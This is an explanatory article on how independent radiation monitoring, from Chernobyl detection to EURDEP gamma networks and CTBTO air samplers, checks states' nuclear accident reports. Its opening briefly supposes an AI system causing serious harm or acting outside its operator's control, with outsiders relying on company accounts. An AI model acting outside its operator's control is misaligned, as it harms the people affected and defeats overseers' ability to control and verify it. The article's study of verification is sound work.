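# Independent radiation monitoring as a check on state accident reports, and whether AI incidents could be checked in the same way

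## What a radioactive release leaves behind, and who must report it

Independent radiation monitoring is the measurement of radioactivity by someone outside the control of the state whose reports are being checked. Governments began to use it widely to check one another's accident reports after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Detectors in Sweden, Finland and Denmark picked up the fallout on 28 April, hours before Moscow announced the accident. European governments now knew that fallout from a foreign accident could reach them without warning, and many built automatic detector networks and shared the readings (Sangiorgi, Hernández-Ceballos et al., *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP)*, 2020).

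Similarly, when an AI system causes serious harm or acts outside its operator's control, outsiders depend largely on the company's own account. Since 2023, researchers have proposed various ways for outsiders to verify what AI companies do. Whether any of these methods could work as radiation detectors do depends first on why the detectors work.

### What a release consists of

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium or plutonium atoms. Most of the fragments are radionuclides, which are radioactive forms of elements such as iodine, caesium and xenon. If an accident releases them, some escape as gas and some as fine particles. Xenon, a noble gas, reacts with almost nothing, so it passes through barriers that hold other elements back. Caesium and ruthenium travel mostly on particles, while iodine travels both as a gas and on particles. Peak values in the Swedish National Institute of Radiation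 Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) suggest that only about a fifth of the airborne iodine in Stockholm in 1986 was on particles. The air filters used there also held "hot particles", specks rich in metals such as zirconium, cerium and ruthenium.

Wind carries both forms across borders because neither falls out of the air quickly. A Swedish helicopter crew found the Chernobyl cloud between 200 and 1,000 metres above the sea, densest at around 700 metres. The reactor kept releasing material for about ten days as the winds changed, and a second, weaker cloud reached Sweden from the south-east around 9 May. The material eventually spread over the whole northern hemisphere, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016).

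Where the particles land depends heavily on rain. Outdoor radiation rose to roughly a hundred times its usual level around the town of Gävle, where it rained as the cloud passed, but some of Sweden's permanent stations detected no increase. A detector in the wrong place can therefore miss even a very large accident.

### What the mixture reveals about its origin

Each radionuclide has its own half-life, the time in which half of any quantity decays. It is eight days for iodine-131 and thirty years for caesium-137. About a thousandth is left after ten half-lives, so iodine-131 is almost gone after eighty days, while caesium-137 stays in the soil for generations. Many radionuclides also emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a laboratory can tell them apart on the same filter. Their proportions help the laboratory work out how, and how recently, they were produced.

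The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 can help distinguish a nuclear explosion from a reactor release. In a reactor that has run for months, short-lived xenon-135 decays about as fast as it is produced, while longer-lived xenon-133 has time to build up. A nuclear explosion produces both in an instant. According to *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes*, the ratio may be ten thousand times higher after an underground explosion than in a reactor release. This difference matters because a small underground or underwater test may release only gases. *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* gives this as the reason for monitoring four forms of xenon in particular.

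A damaged reactor releases a much broader mixture. Swedish laboratories identified around 40 radionuclides on their early Chernobyl filters. These included two forms of caesium, and six weeks later the ground still held 0.6 units of caesium-134 for every unit of caesium-137. Caesium-134 forms in quantity only when neutrons irradiate fuel for a long time, so weapon fallout contains very little of it.

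A leak from fuel reprocessing leaves different traces from a reactor accident. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium, normally after the fuel has cooled for years. By then the iodine-131 has decayed, and a leak from one step of the chemistry may carry mainly one element. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports that stations across Europe found ruthenium-106 in the autumn of 2017 with no other reactor products, whereas a damaged reactor would be expected to release others too. Laboratories can also measure stable isotopes, which are not radioactive. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured those of ruthenium on air filters from that period and found them consistent with a civilian source.

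Plants that make radionuclides for hospitals can release xenon that resembles that of an explosion, because they irradiate uranium briefly and process it soon afterwards. They emit the xenon in short bursts, and some single bursts have reached ten thousand times the most that a power reactor emits in a day. According to *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution*, these plants dominate the world's xenon background. The paper also examined a Canadian research reactor while it was making no medical isotopes, and found that its emissions often looked more like those of an explosion than those of a power reactor. It concludes that composition alone cannot screen such emissions out.

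Sometimes a station detects only one form of radioactive xenon, so there is no ratio to calculate. After North Korea's announced test of January 2016, a treaty station collected samples with a good deal of xenon-133 but no other detectable form. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* shows by calculation that xenon-131m, the form most likely to accompany it, would have been too dilute for the station to register. A mixture can rule out many possible origins but may still leave more than one.

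### Units, and the radiation that is always there

The becquerel is a very small unit, equal to one radioactive decay per second. The amount of a radionuclide in each cubic metre of air is called its activity concentration. For radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, the worldwide indoor average is about 50 becquerels per cubic metre, so an ordinary bedroom of 30 cubic metres holds about 1,500 becquerels of it.

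Sieverts measure the effect of radiation on a person, whereas becquerels only count decays. A dose in sieverts is the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for how harmful the type of radiation is and how sensitive the exposed organs are. One sievert is a large dose, so everyday doses are given in millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert). A chest X-ray and a return flight between New York and Paris each give about 0.05 millisieverts.

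Gamma dose rate is the strength of gamma radiation at a place, usually measured in nanosieverts (billionths of a sievert) per hour. Outdoors in Germany it is normally between 50 and 180 nanosieverts per hour, according to *The ODL measuring network*, a page by the country's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS). The rate depends on the local ground and varies slightly with the weather. Rain raises it temporarily by washing radon's decay products out of the air, and snow cover lowers it by blocking some of the radiation from the soil.

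All of this is part of natural background, the radiation that everyone receives from rock, food, air and space. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, now puts the world average at about 3.0 millisieverts a year, with regional averages from 1 to 14. Many older texts give 2.4. The committee attributes the difference to better methods and wider data, especially on radon, rather than to a rise in exposure. Breathing radon and related radionuclides accounts for 1.8 of the 3.0 millisieverts, and food and drink for another 0.5. An outdoor gamma detector can register only the remaining 0.7 millisieverts a year, which reach the body from the ground and from space and work out at roughly 80 nanosieverts per hour.

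A gamma detector can register a release only if it adds enough radiation to stand out above that background, which already shifts with the rain. When traces from the damaged Fukushima reactors in Japan reached Germany in 2011, the German gamma network registered no increase, and only special equipment for trace analysis found them. Air samplers can detect smaller amounts because they pull large volumes of air through a filter, and a laboratory then measures the gamma energies of the material it caught. The highest ruthenium-106 concentration that European stations reported in 2017 was 0.145 becquerels per cubic metre, less than a three-hundredth of the radon concentration in an average house. The lowest was below a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre.

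### The duty to notify

On 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect a month later, and OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties. The treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state that has an accident to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the countries that the release does or may affect, and to say what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. The state must then supply what it knows of the cause, the composition and quantity of the release, the weather, its own monitoring results and the protective steps it is taking. The duty arises only if the release has crossed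 or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty sets no dose or concentration threshold for significance and names no one else to decide, so the state where the accident happened makes that judgement itself, when it may be the only one with data from the plant.

The rest of the treaty does little to correct this. A government that believes a neighbour has kept silent can open a dispute, but it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only after a year without a settlement, and states can opt out of both when they join. The treaty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste, transport and radioactive sources but does not mention nuclear weapons, and reporting accidents outside its scope is voluntary. Since 1987, European Union law has required a member state to inform the European Commission without delay once it decides on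 widespread measures to protect its population. An evacuation is harder to hide than a private judgement about "significance", though the state concerned still decides whether to order one.

### What "independent" means here

Governments own nearly all the detectors that matter for independent monitoring. Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) runs about 1,700 probes, most of them on public land, and notes that the German states have further networks around nuclear sites, paid for by the plant operators. Some non-governmental groups also run detectors. One civil-society association has gamma sensors around four nuclear plants in Belgium, France and the Netherlands, but TDRM's *monitoring radioactivity around nuclear facilities Doel, Tihange, Chooz, Borssele* warns users to treat the readings only as indicators of abnormalities and trends.

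Whether a detector is independent depends on whose statement it is used to check. A federal German probe is independent of a Russian ministry that denies a release, and of a German power company, but not of the German government. If that government wished to play down an accident at home, the useful readings would be the Swiss, French or Czech ones. The check works because the detectors have many separate owners. A government can withhold its own data, but it cannot control what its neighbours measure and publish. On 28 April 1986 Finnish and Danish laboratories confirmed within hours what Swedish ones had found. Even the IAEA relies on there being many owners, and during the ruthenium episode of 2017 it formally asked the European networks for their results.

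The arrangement is weak where one government owns every detector within reach of the plume. Another weakness is that neighbouring governments can have their own reasons to keep quiet.

### Four things a check may do

A measurement can detect a release, identify what kind of event produced it, locate the source, or confirm or contradict what a state has said. A network may manage one of these and fail at the next, though Sweden did all four in a single day.

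The release was discovered by accident on the morning of 28 April, when monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant sounded as employees left after walking across open ground. Forsmark sent non-essential staff home, although its own buildings and stacks showed nothing abnormal. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection heard of the alarm at about ten o'clock. Some of its 25 permanent gamma stations, left over from the years of atmospheric bomb tests, had begun to register higher levels the day before, but the institute started to collect their data systematically only later on the morning of the 28th.

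Identifying the release required a different instrument, the sensitive air samplers that the National Defence Research Institute ran to watch for nuclear tests. At 12.15, when the institute learned of the presumed release at Forsmark, it analysed the filter just taken from its Stockholm station. Several ratios between radionuclides pointed to a reactor accident.

To locate the reactor, the institute used backward modelling, which traces the path of air to a detector from weather records. The Stockholm air had passed over Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left several candidate sites in the Soviet Union: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. The radiation authority had this result by about one o'clock. That afternoon, air force jets sampled the air at altitudes up to 12 kilometres, partly to rule out the remote possibility that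 a satellite carrying a reactor had fallen back to Earth.

By early afternoon Sweden knew the kind of event and had a short list of places, but there was no official statement to test. Radio Moscow broadcast one at 20.00, according to WISE's *Accident and immediate consequences*. SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* also places the Soviet confirmation in the evening. The statement fitted the Swedish findings, since it reported a reactor accident at a site on the list. If Moscow had denied any accident, the alarm at Forsmark would not have been enough to refute it, because the alarm was equally compatible with a leak in Sweden. The filter and the wind records would have been the main evidence against the denial, and even they would have left five Soviet sites to choose from. The Swedish measurements could not confirm or refute what the broadcast said about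 casualties.

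## Gamma-dose networks and the European data exchange, 1986 to 2026

West Germany had about 1,200 automatic radiation stations when the Chernobyl cloud arrived in 1986, but only ten were sensitive enough to register it. BfS's *What's the purpose of an ODL measuring system?* (ODL is the German abbreviation for local dose rate) explains that Cold War civil defence planners had wanted a network to measure the far higher radiation levels that would follow a nuclear attack. In the early years, collecting a complete set of readings took seven or eight hours, because a warning office telephoned each station in turn and waited about two minutes for its reading.

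After the accident the network began to monitor natural background radiation permanently, because a small rise is recognisable only against a record of the normal level. BfS took over the network in 1997 and modernised it, and data from every station now arrive in about ten minutes. Documents from the 2010s list 1,800 stations, but BfS's February 2024 breakdown by type of data connection adds up to 1,707.

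### One reading, from probe to map

A German probe stands one metre above level grass, if possible with no building within 20 metres. BfS's *DAS DEUTSCHE MESSNETZ FÜR RADIOAKTIVITÄT* (2013) explains that asphalt is avoided because a shower would wash fallout off it, and the probe would then badly underestimate the contamination of the area. The probe contains two Geiger-Müller tubes, sealed tubes of gas under high voltage. A gamma ray that frees an electron in the tube sets off a brief discharge, which the electronics count as a pulse. One tube covers ordinary levels and the other very high ones. Together they measure from 20 nanosieverts per hour (nSv/h) up to 5 sieverts per hour, a rate that would probably give a person a fatal dose within an hour or two. The pulses are alike whatever the energy of the gamma ray, so the tubes cannot identify which radionuclide emitted it.

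The smallest rise the probe can register depends on the averaging time. *THE GERMAN DOSE RATE MONITORING NETWORK AND IMPLEMENTED DATA HARMONIZATION TECHNIQUES* (Stöhlker, Bleher and colleagues, 2018) gives calibration figures that can be used to estimate it. At 100 nSv/h the low-dose tube counts about 96 pulses a minute, plus about 16 that originate in the tube itself. Because radioactive decay is random, a count of N pulses typically scatters by the square root of N, which is about 11 for a count of 112. That corresponds to 11 nSv/h, so one-minute readings vary by about a tenth even when the radiation is steady. Averaging over ten minutes cuts the scatter to about 3.5 nSv/h, and averaging over an hour cuts it to about 1.4 nSv/h. Longer averages therefore reveal smaller rises but take longer to show them. BfS puts the sensitivity of its ten-minute series at roughly 20 nSv/h.

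A data logger, usually in a nearby building, receives the counts every ten seconds and adds every six to get a one-minute value. The short interval helps identify lightning and electrical noise, which produce a burst of pulses in one ten-second block and almost none in the next.

The logger also sets the station's alarm threshold, and resets it every minute. It takes the last 1,000 one-minute values, about 17 hours' worth, and calculates their mean and standard deviation (a measure of scatter). It drops every value more than two standard deviations from the mean, recalculates, and repeats until there is nothing left to drop. Then:

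threshold = mean + 6 × standard deviation

With the scatter calculated above, a quiet station's threshold would be roughly 50 to 65 nSv/h above its average, depending on how much dropping outliers narrows the spread. Random scatter alone almost never reaches six standard deviations. Because the threshold follows the recent average, it also adjusts when snow covers the ground. But a very slow rise could pull the threshold up with it, and staff would have to notice the rise in the daily data check.

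If the readings stay above the threshold for more than three minutes, the logger contacts the network centre without waiting for its next hourly transfer, then sends data every ten minutes for at least two hours. BfS has six centres, in or near Berlin, Bonn, Freiburg, Munich, Rendsburg and Salzgitter, and each can collect and process the whole country's data if the others fail. BfS says an on-call team investigates alerts around the clock. Under the 2013 procedure, two neighbouring stations had to exceed their thresholds before the system raised a "pre-alarm".

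The reading goes from the national centre to EURDEP, the exchange through which about 40 national networks share data. EURDEP has three central nodes: the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy; BfS in Freiburg; and the Commission's energy department in Luxembourg. Each node collects the data from all the national servers, so the exchange can keep working if one or two are lost. The Ispra node also checks the data, loads them into a database and supplies the websites. Sangiorgi and colleagues found that most countries sent their readings within two hours of the measurement. Countries must send data at least once a day in normal times and at least once every two hours in an emergency.

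Finally, EURDEP publishes the readings on a public map. The simple version shows the average and maximum at each place over the past 24 hours, and the advanced version shows hourly averages for up to the past 35 days. Government users have a separate restricted site with all the data. In a 2018 talk, Sangiorgi's co-author Marc De Cort of the Joint Research Centre noted that the public site showed each country's readings after a delay that the country imposed.

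### Rain and other false alarms

Most rises on these maps come from rain, which washes dust carrying two of radon's decay products, lead-214 and bismuth-214, out of the air and onto the ground around the detector. Readings can rise to up to double the normal level, according to BfS's *Information on the interpretation of ODL measuring results*. In 2013 BfS counted about 70 pre-alarms a year from heavy rain.

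Measurements in Bilbao, on Spain's rainy north coast, support this account. *Gamma Dose Rate Measurements in Northern Spain* (Alegría, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 days with a galerna, a sudden violent wind that sometimes brings rain. On the wet days, the gamma dose rate rose in the afternoon while the radon concentration in the air stayed below its average for galerna days. On the dry days, the radon concentration was above that average and the dose rate dipped slightly. If extra radon in the air were raising the dose rate, the two should have risen together. Rain moving the radioactive material from the air to the ground would explain the opposite pattern.

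An analyst who sees a station jump from 80 to 150 nSv/h checks the rainfall first. BfS compares the dose rate with the weather service's rain radar, and about 160 of its probes stand on the weather service's measuring fields. Every detector in the Greek network has a rain gauge beside it, according to *PROCEDURES TO MEASURE MEAN AMBIENT DOSE EQUIVALENT RATES USING ELECTRET ION CHAMBERS*. Sixteen countries were sending weather readings to EURDEP in February 2019, but Germany was not.

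A rise in the dose rate during rain can be natural, but it can also come from a real radioactive cloud, which leaves most of its fallout where it rains. How fast the reading falls afterwards is better evidence than the timing of the rain. Lead-214 and bismuth-214, which cause the natural rise, both have half-lives of less than half an hour, and BfS finds that the dose rate after rain typically halves every 30 minutes. Three hours after the rain stops, only about a sixty-fourth of the excess is left. Iodine-131 on the ground would lose about one per cent in the same three hours, and caesium-137 practically nothing. Waiting a few hours will therefore settle most cases, but a real cloud could travel a long way in that time.

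Comparing neighbouring stations helps to identify faulty equipment. At exposed sites, wind can shake the wire inside a tube until the tube discharges by itself. BfS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this fault in a probe on a 40-metre aluminium lighthouse near Kiel, where it cannot be remedied. An ageing tube may produce a second pulse after each real one, doubling its reading for an hour or more, which resembles the effect of rain. German probes check for this by counting pulses that follow another within two thousandths of a second, which normally make up less than two per cent of the total. If readings rise at one station but not at those around it, the most likely cause is a fault or a local shower. But a rain front raises readings at one station after another as it crosses the country, much as a radioactive cloud would. Agreement among neighbouring stations is good evidence that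 the radiation is real, but not that it is artificial.

Some networks adjust their alarm levels for rain. The Basque network, which includes the Bilbao station, uses the previous year's readings to set separate levels for dry and wet weather, and switches between them according to the rain gauge. But a wet-weather level high enough to ignore natural washout may also be too high to detect a small release that comes down with the rain. *Calculation of the Increase in Dose Rate Due to Precipitation* (Alegría, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for predicting the natural rise directly. The model follows radon products from the air into falling drops, then into a film of water about three millimetres deep on the surfaces around the detector. Its predictions agreed well with measurements in 50 spells of rain. A network could in principle subtract the predicted rise and monitor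 what is left, but the model has so far been tried at only one station, and the paper calls the work a proof of concept.

A detector that measures the energy of each gamma ray solves this more directly. About 20 German stations near nuclear sites have had one since 2018, and BfS's *Monitoring of the ambient gamma dose rate* says these probes produce a spectrum every ten minutes. Analysts can see whether a slight rise comes from bismuth-214 or from something made in a reactor. The other 1,700 or so stations still depend on the indirect methods.

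### Where countries put their stations

Sangiorgi and colleagues distinguish four ways of placing stations, which countries often combine. Countries can spread stations in an even grid across their territory, put most of them along the border, or concentrate them around nuclear plants or around large cities. Border placement is common in countries without nuclear plants.

Where a country places its detectors affects what its network can check. A ring of detectors around the country's own plant gives early warning of an accident there, but detects a foreign release only if the cloud passes over it. Stations on the border are well placed to detect a neighbour's release. Stations in cities are the most useful for deciding whether people should stay indoors, because most people live there.

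Germany combines an even grid of roughly 20 by 20 kilometres with a denser one around nuclear installations. BfS also plans more probes in cities and better protection against power cuts and cyberattacks. *Public Health Decision Making* reports 37 stations in Poland in 2022, against 1,800 in Germany. Poland is only slightly smaller than Germany, so its stations would be about 90 kilometres apart if they were evenly spaced. A cloud that has not yet spread out could pass between two of them, and both could easily miss a patch of heavy fallout from a single shower. Sweden's stations had this problem in 1986, when some registered nothing.

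Cost is one reason networks are sparse, though a single station is not expensive. Stöhlker and colleagues put the cost of a complete German station at about €4,500, of which €3,000 is for installation, mainly digging the trench for the cable between the probe and the logger. Some other operators save this money by mounting detectors on walls or roofs, where readings differ from those over open grass even with the same probe.

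Readings also depend on altitude. By the formula BfS uses for its own tubes, cosmic radiation adds about 42 nSv/h at sea level and about 57 nSv/h at 1,000 metres. Pulses that originate in the tube itself add more, and their number varies between tubes. To compare instruments, BfS runs up to 20 detectors from different countries side by side on Schauinsland, a mountain near Freiburg. Even so, a colour change at a border on the European map may only reflect a different make of probe. It is safer to compare each station with its own past readings than with a station across the border.

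### What a gamma station can and cannot see

Air samplers would easily detect a large cloud containing 0.1 becquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre of air. The highest concentration of ruthenium-106 that European stations reported in 2017 was only slightly greater.

The gamma dose rate at the ground follows from a simple energy balance. A decay of caesium-137 releases on average about 0.56 million electronvolts as gamma rays, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. In a uniform cloud much wider than the distance that gamma rays travel in air, each kilogram of air absorbs as much energy as it emits. A detector near the ground has cloud only above it and receives about half of that. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the energy absorbed per kilogram each second is:

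½ × 0.1 × (9 × 10⁻¹⁴) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

Over an hour, this comes to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per kilogram. For gamma rays, one joule per kilogram is close to one sievert, so the cloud adds about 0.015 nSv/h.

A published figure for radon provides a check on the caesium result. Alegría and colleagues report that radon products add 0.5 nSv/h for each becquerel per cubic metre of air. At 0.1 becquerels per cubic metre, they would add 0.05 nSv/h, about three times the result for caesium. This is consistent with the gamma energy they emit, which is also about three times as much.

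The caesium cloud raises the reading by less than one part in 5,000 against a background of 100 nSv/h. The random scatter of an hourly average is about ninety times larger than that rise, and an ordinary rain shower can add several thousand times as much. BfS gives the sensitivity of its ten-minute values as 20 nSv/h. To raise the reading by that much, the air would have to contain around 130 becquerels per cubic metre, more than a thousand times the concentration in the example.

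Rain makes detection more likely because it concentrates the material on the ground. If a shower washed all the caesium out of a layer of air 1,000 metres deep, each square metre of ground would receive 100 becquerels. Caesium-137 on the ground adds about 2 nSv/h for every 1,000 becquerels per square metre, so the deposit would add about 0.2 nSv/h. That is more than ten times the effect of the cloud but still far too little to notice. A deposit a hundred times larger would show in the readings, even after the cloud had gone. *Novel environmental monitoring detector for discriminating fallout and airborne radioactivity* points out that present stations cannot distinguish radioactive material in the air from material on the ground. Readings over the following hours give a clue, since they drop when a cloud of gas moves on and stay up if particles have settled.

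Gamma stations can therefore detect a large release that passes nearby, or one from farther away that comes down with heavy rain. The hundredfold rise around Gävle in 1986 is the clearest case. They cannot detect the remains of a distant accident. The traces from Fukushima amounted to a few thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre in Germany, which by the same arithmetic adds less than a thousandth of a nanosievert per hour. Nor could they detect the ruthenium cloud of 2017. Sangiorgi and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole episode gave people in Budapest less external radiation than natural background gives them in five seconds. Plutonium emits very little penetrating gamma radiation, so a gamma station could miss even a serious local release of it.

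A sustained rise at several stations, with no rain to explain it, is strong evidence against a government's denial of a release. Normal readings are much weaker evidence for the denial, because they are also compatible with a small release or a large one that the wind carried elsewhere.

### How the exchange grew

EURDEP implements part of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (1987), which requires states to notify the European Commission of widespread protective measures. The duty applies whether the accident happened on the state's own territory or the state detected dangerous levels of radiation from elsewhere.

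The decision also makes other states an official source of data, alongside the state that had the accident. A member state that receives such a notification must send the Commission the radioactivity levels its own facilities measure, and the Commission must forward them to all the other member states at once. The Commission must also pass on anything it learns about accidents or significant rises in radioactivity outside the Community, especially in adjacent countries. The decision has two large gaps, however. A state may withhold details for national security reasons, and the procedure starts only when a member state takes widespread protective measures, so an unexplained trace too weak to endanger anyone does not start it.

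According to Sangiorgi and colleagues, six countries at first exchanged data from about 300 stations by e-mail once a week, each in its own format. The paper dates this to 1985, probably a slip for 1995, since it puts EURDEP's launch in 1994. De Cort's 2018 list shows 12 countries taking part in 1996. France and the Czech Republic had joined by 1998, Italy by 2002, and Belgium and Russia by 2003. Belarus followed in 2015 and Ukraine in 2016, three decades after Chernobyl. By 2019 there were 40 networks with about 5,500 automatic stations, most of them able to report hourly in an emergency.

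Membership is now compulsory for EU states. Other countries join voluntarily, usually under a written agreement with the Commission. They have an incentive to join because a participant that submits its own readings gets full access to everyone else's. A small country with a few dozen stations can therefore see readings from several thousand.

Since 2014 EURDEP has also passed the European readings to IRMIS, the IAEA's worldwide collection. The two organisations agreed on a global system in 2010 and at first intended to base it on EURDEP. In the end IRMIS only collects and displays data, whereas EURDEP also distributes them among its members. The IAEA's *Sharing Large Amounts of Radiation Monitoring Data in Nuclear and Radiological Emergencies* describes the routine supply of readings as voluntary. The routine supply is meant to ensure that the connection works in an emergency. The IAEA also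 stresses that IRMIS is not an early warning system.

The agency has nevertheless used IRMIS to reassure the public. On 27 June 2025, after attacks had severely damaged several Iranian nuclear facilities, its director general, Rafael Grossi, cited IRMIS data in a statement that radiation levels in the Gulf region remained normal. Counter-IED Report's *IAEA* carries the statement. Readings from other Gulf countries did not depend on the word of Iran or the states that had attacked it. They were good evidence that no large release had crossed the Gulf, but the gamma stations were too far away to show much about contamination at the sites themselves.

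### Whether EURDEP is a check on states

EURDEP's rules suggest that it is not meant to be an independent check on state accident reports. Its website states that the platform has no alerting function and that most of the measurements are unvalidated. It forbids users to act on the data before consulting the provider, and it warns that high values, even at several neighbouring stations, do not prove a real increase. The providers own the data, and researchers need their written agreement to use it.

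The legal reason for the ban on alerting is that formal notification goes through a separate message system, ECURIE (the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange), in which a government takes responsibility for what it reports. An automatic alarm based on raw readings would compete with that system. The practical reason is that such alarms would often be wrong. If every network had as many rain alarms per station as Germany had in 2013, Europe's 5,500 stations would produce more than 200 a year. The software can still send automatic messages, and De Cort's list of them includes an optional one for high values and a compulsory one when a country's gamma data have been missing for 48 hours.

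Validation takes time, so providers send their readings unvalidated and later mark them as verified or implausible. BfS checks its readings once a day, and a radioactive cloud can cross several countries in that time.

Consultation is necessary because the operator may be the only one who knows what happened at a station. BfS aims to test every probe on site every three years by holding a caesium source to it, which raises the reading to around 5,000 nSv/h, about fifty times the normal level. A foreign observer without the maintenance schedule could mistake such a peak for a serious accident. BfS carried out 495 of these tests in 2015, more than one a day.

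These rules are sensible for avoiding panic, but they assume that the provider is honest. If the provider is the state under suspicion, it could blame a faulty probe when consulted. It could also change the record, because providers can overwrite or delete values they have already submitted, which there are innocent reasons to do. In response to the question of censorship, BfS says that it never changes a measured value in its own network and only adds a note on its status, but nothing in EURDEP's design compels other providers to do the same. Other participants offer some protection because they can download each reading as soon as it arrives and may have a copy of the original.

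The rules matter much less when the readings come from a country other than the one where the accident happened. A government needs no foreign permission to act on readings from its own stations, and if it wants to compare them with a third country's, it can telephone a provider that has no reason to conceal the accident. EURDEP's main contribution to independent monitoring is to make this comparison quick, but it cannot provide readings from places that have no stations. Teige's *Radiation Levels Hold Steady After Deadly Blast in Russia* reports that after the December 2026 explosion in Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons city, Slovakia's nuclear regulator looked up the nearest accessible stations in two international networks. Neither network had an accessible station in Sarov.

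## Air samplers and the test-ban treaty stations, 1996 to 2026

Air samplers measured the Fukushima traces of 2011 and the ruthenium cloud of 2017, which were far too weak for gamma networks to detect. They can measure such low levels because they collect the radioactive particles from thousands of cubic metres of air on one filter, which staff can place next to a detector.

The only worldwide network of such samplers is part of the International Monitoring System. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs it from Vienna to verify the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in 1996. Most of the system's stations record shock waves in the ground or sound in the oceans and the atmosphere. Their recordings can show that something exploded, and where, but only radioactive material can show that the explosion was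 nuclear, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring*.

### How a filter can detect so little

*The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* reproduces the report on a sample that a New Zealand station collected on the last two days of 2000. The sampler drew in 19,720 cubic metres of air in just under 24 hours, enough to fill a cube 27 metres on each side.

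Suppose that this air had contained 10 microbecquerels (millionths of a becquerel) of caesium-137 per cubic metre. The CTBTO's filters retain more than 85 per cent of the particles that reach them, so the filter would have held about:

19,720 × 0.00001 × 0.85 ≈ 0.17 becquerels

That is one decay every six seconds. Over a day of measurement, about 14,500 atoms would decay, and about 85 per cent of those decays would produce a gamma ray of the energy characteristic of caesium-137. Most of these gamma rays would miss the detector or leave only part of their energy in it. If it recorded three in every hundred at full energy, a plausible figure for a large detector close to the filter, the result would be:

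14,500 × 0.85 × 0.03 ≈ 370 counts

The detector is a crystal of very pure germanium, which measures gamma energies so precisely that the 370 counts form a narrow peak. Only background radiation of almost exactly the same energy can obscure them. If there were 400 background counts in that narrow band, their random scatter would be the square root of 400, or 20, and nobody could overlook the peak. A formula that the chemist Lloyd Currie published in 1968 gives the smallest peak that an analyst would detect 95 times out of 100:

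2.7 + 4.65 × √400 ≈ 96 counts

Under these assumptions, 96 counts correspond to about 2.6 microbecquerels per cubic metre. A German gamma probe would show a clear rise within ten minutes only at around 130 becquerels per cubic metre, 50 million times as much.

### Three days from air to result

A CTBTO particle station takes three days to process each sample, and the sampler collects particles on the first day. It must draw at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour, and stations where an operator changes the filter by hand usually draw about 800, according to Tchekounang Njila and Ekimov's *Air Quality Impact on the Sampling Possibilities of the International Monitoring System*.

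The filter is left alone on the second day because a fresh filter is full of natural radioactivity from radon and its decay products. The lead-214 and bismuth-214 that cause rain alarms in gamma networks disappear within hours, but lead-212, which comes from another isotope of radon, has a half-life of about 10.6 hours. After a day, about a fifth of it is left. Iodine-131 loses only about 8 per cent in the same time, so the wait removes much more of the background than of the signal.

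The germanium detector then measures the filter throughout the third day. The station sends the gamma spectrum to the International Data Centre in Vienna, together with weather readings and data on the equipment's condition. Software looks for peaks and matches them to radionuclides, and an analyst checks the result.

The centre then grades the sample from 1 to 5. Samples at levels 1 and 2 contain only natural radionuclides, in normal and unusual amounts respectively. A level 3 sample contains a man-made radionuclide that the station often detects, and a level 4 sample contains one that is unusual there. A level 5 sample contains several unusual man-made radionuclides, including at least one fission product. If the radionuclides could have come from a nuclear explosion, one of the system's supporting laboratories can independently reanalyse the filter.

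Bombs and damaged reactors both release several fission products, so either can produce a high grade, and analysts have to use the ratios between radionuclides to tell them apart. They also use backward modelling to find where the air came from, although Tchekounang Njila and Ekimov point out that this can never locate a source as precisely as seismic waves can. The CTBTO leaves the final judgement to governments, many of which have their own analysts. In December 2025 it ran a course for them in Vienna, where participants practised subtracting the usual background, identifying the type of source and estimating when the radionuclides had formed.

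A complete spectrum is ready two to three days after air enters the sampler, depending on when during the collection period it entered. The cloud's travel to the station and the analyst's review add more time. A gamma network delivers its readings in about ten minutes, so air samplers are much less useful for deciding whether people should stay indoors. They are better suited to checking what a government said about the accident a few days earlier.

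Goodwin, Davies and colleagues wrote in *Radionuclide measurements of the international monitoring system* (2024) that the method had changed little in 25 years. In 2025, Britton, Davies and Hermanspahn, all of the CTBTO, described newer particle systems that could lower the detection limits and shorten the cycle.

Very few samples need much attention. The 73 working particle stations would produce about 26,600 spectra a year if none missed a day. The Belgian National Data Centre's *Summary of activities in 2023* records that its analysts reviewed 463 that year to decide whether detections flagged in Vienna mattered. They judged most irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest. They looked more closely at a few events, including a little iodine-131 on the remote Atlantic island of St Helena and traces of cerium-144 at several stations in March 2023.

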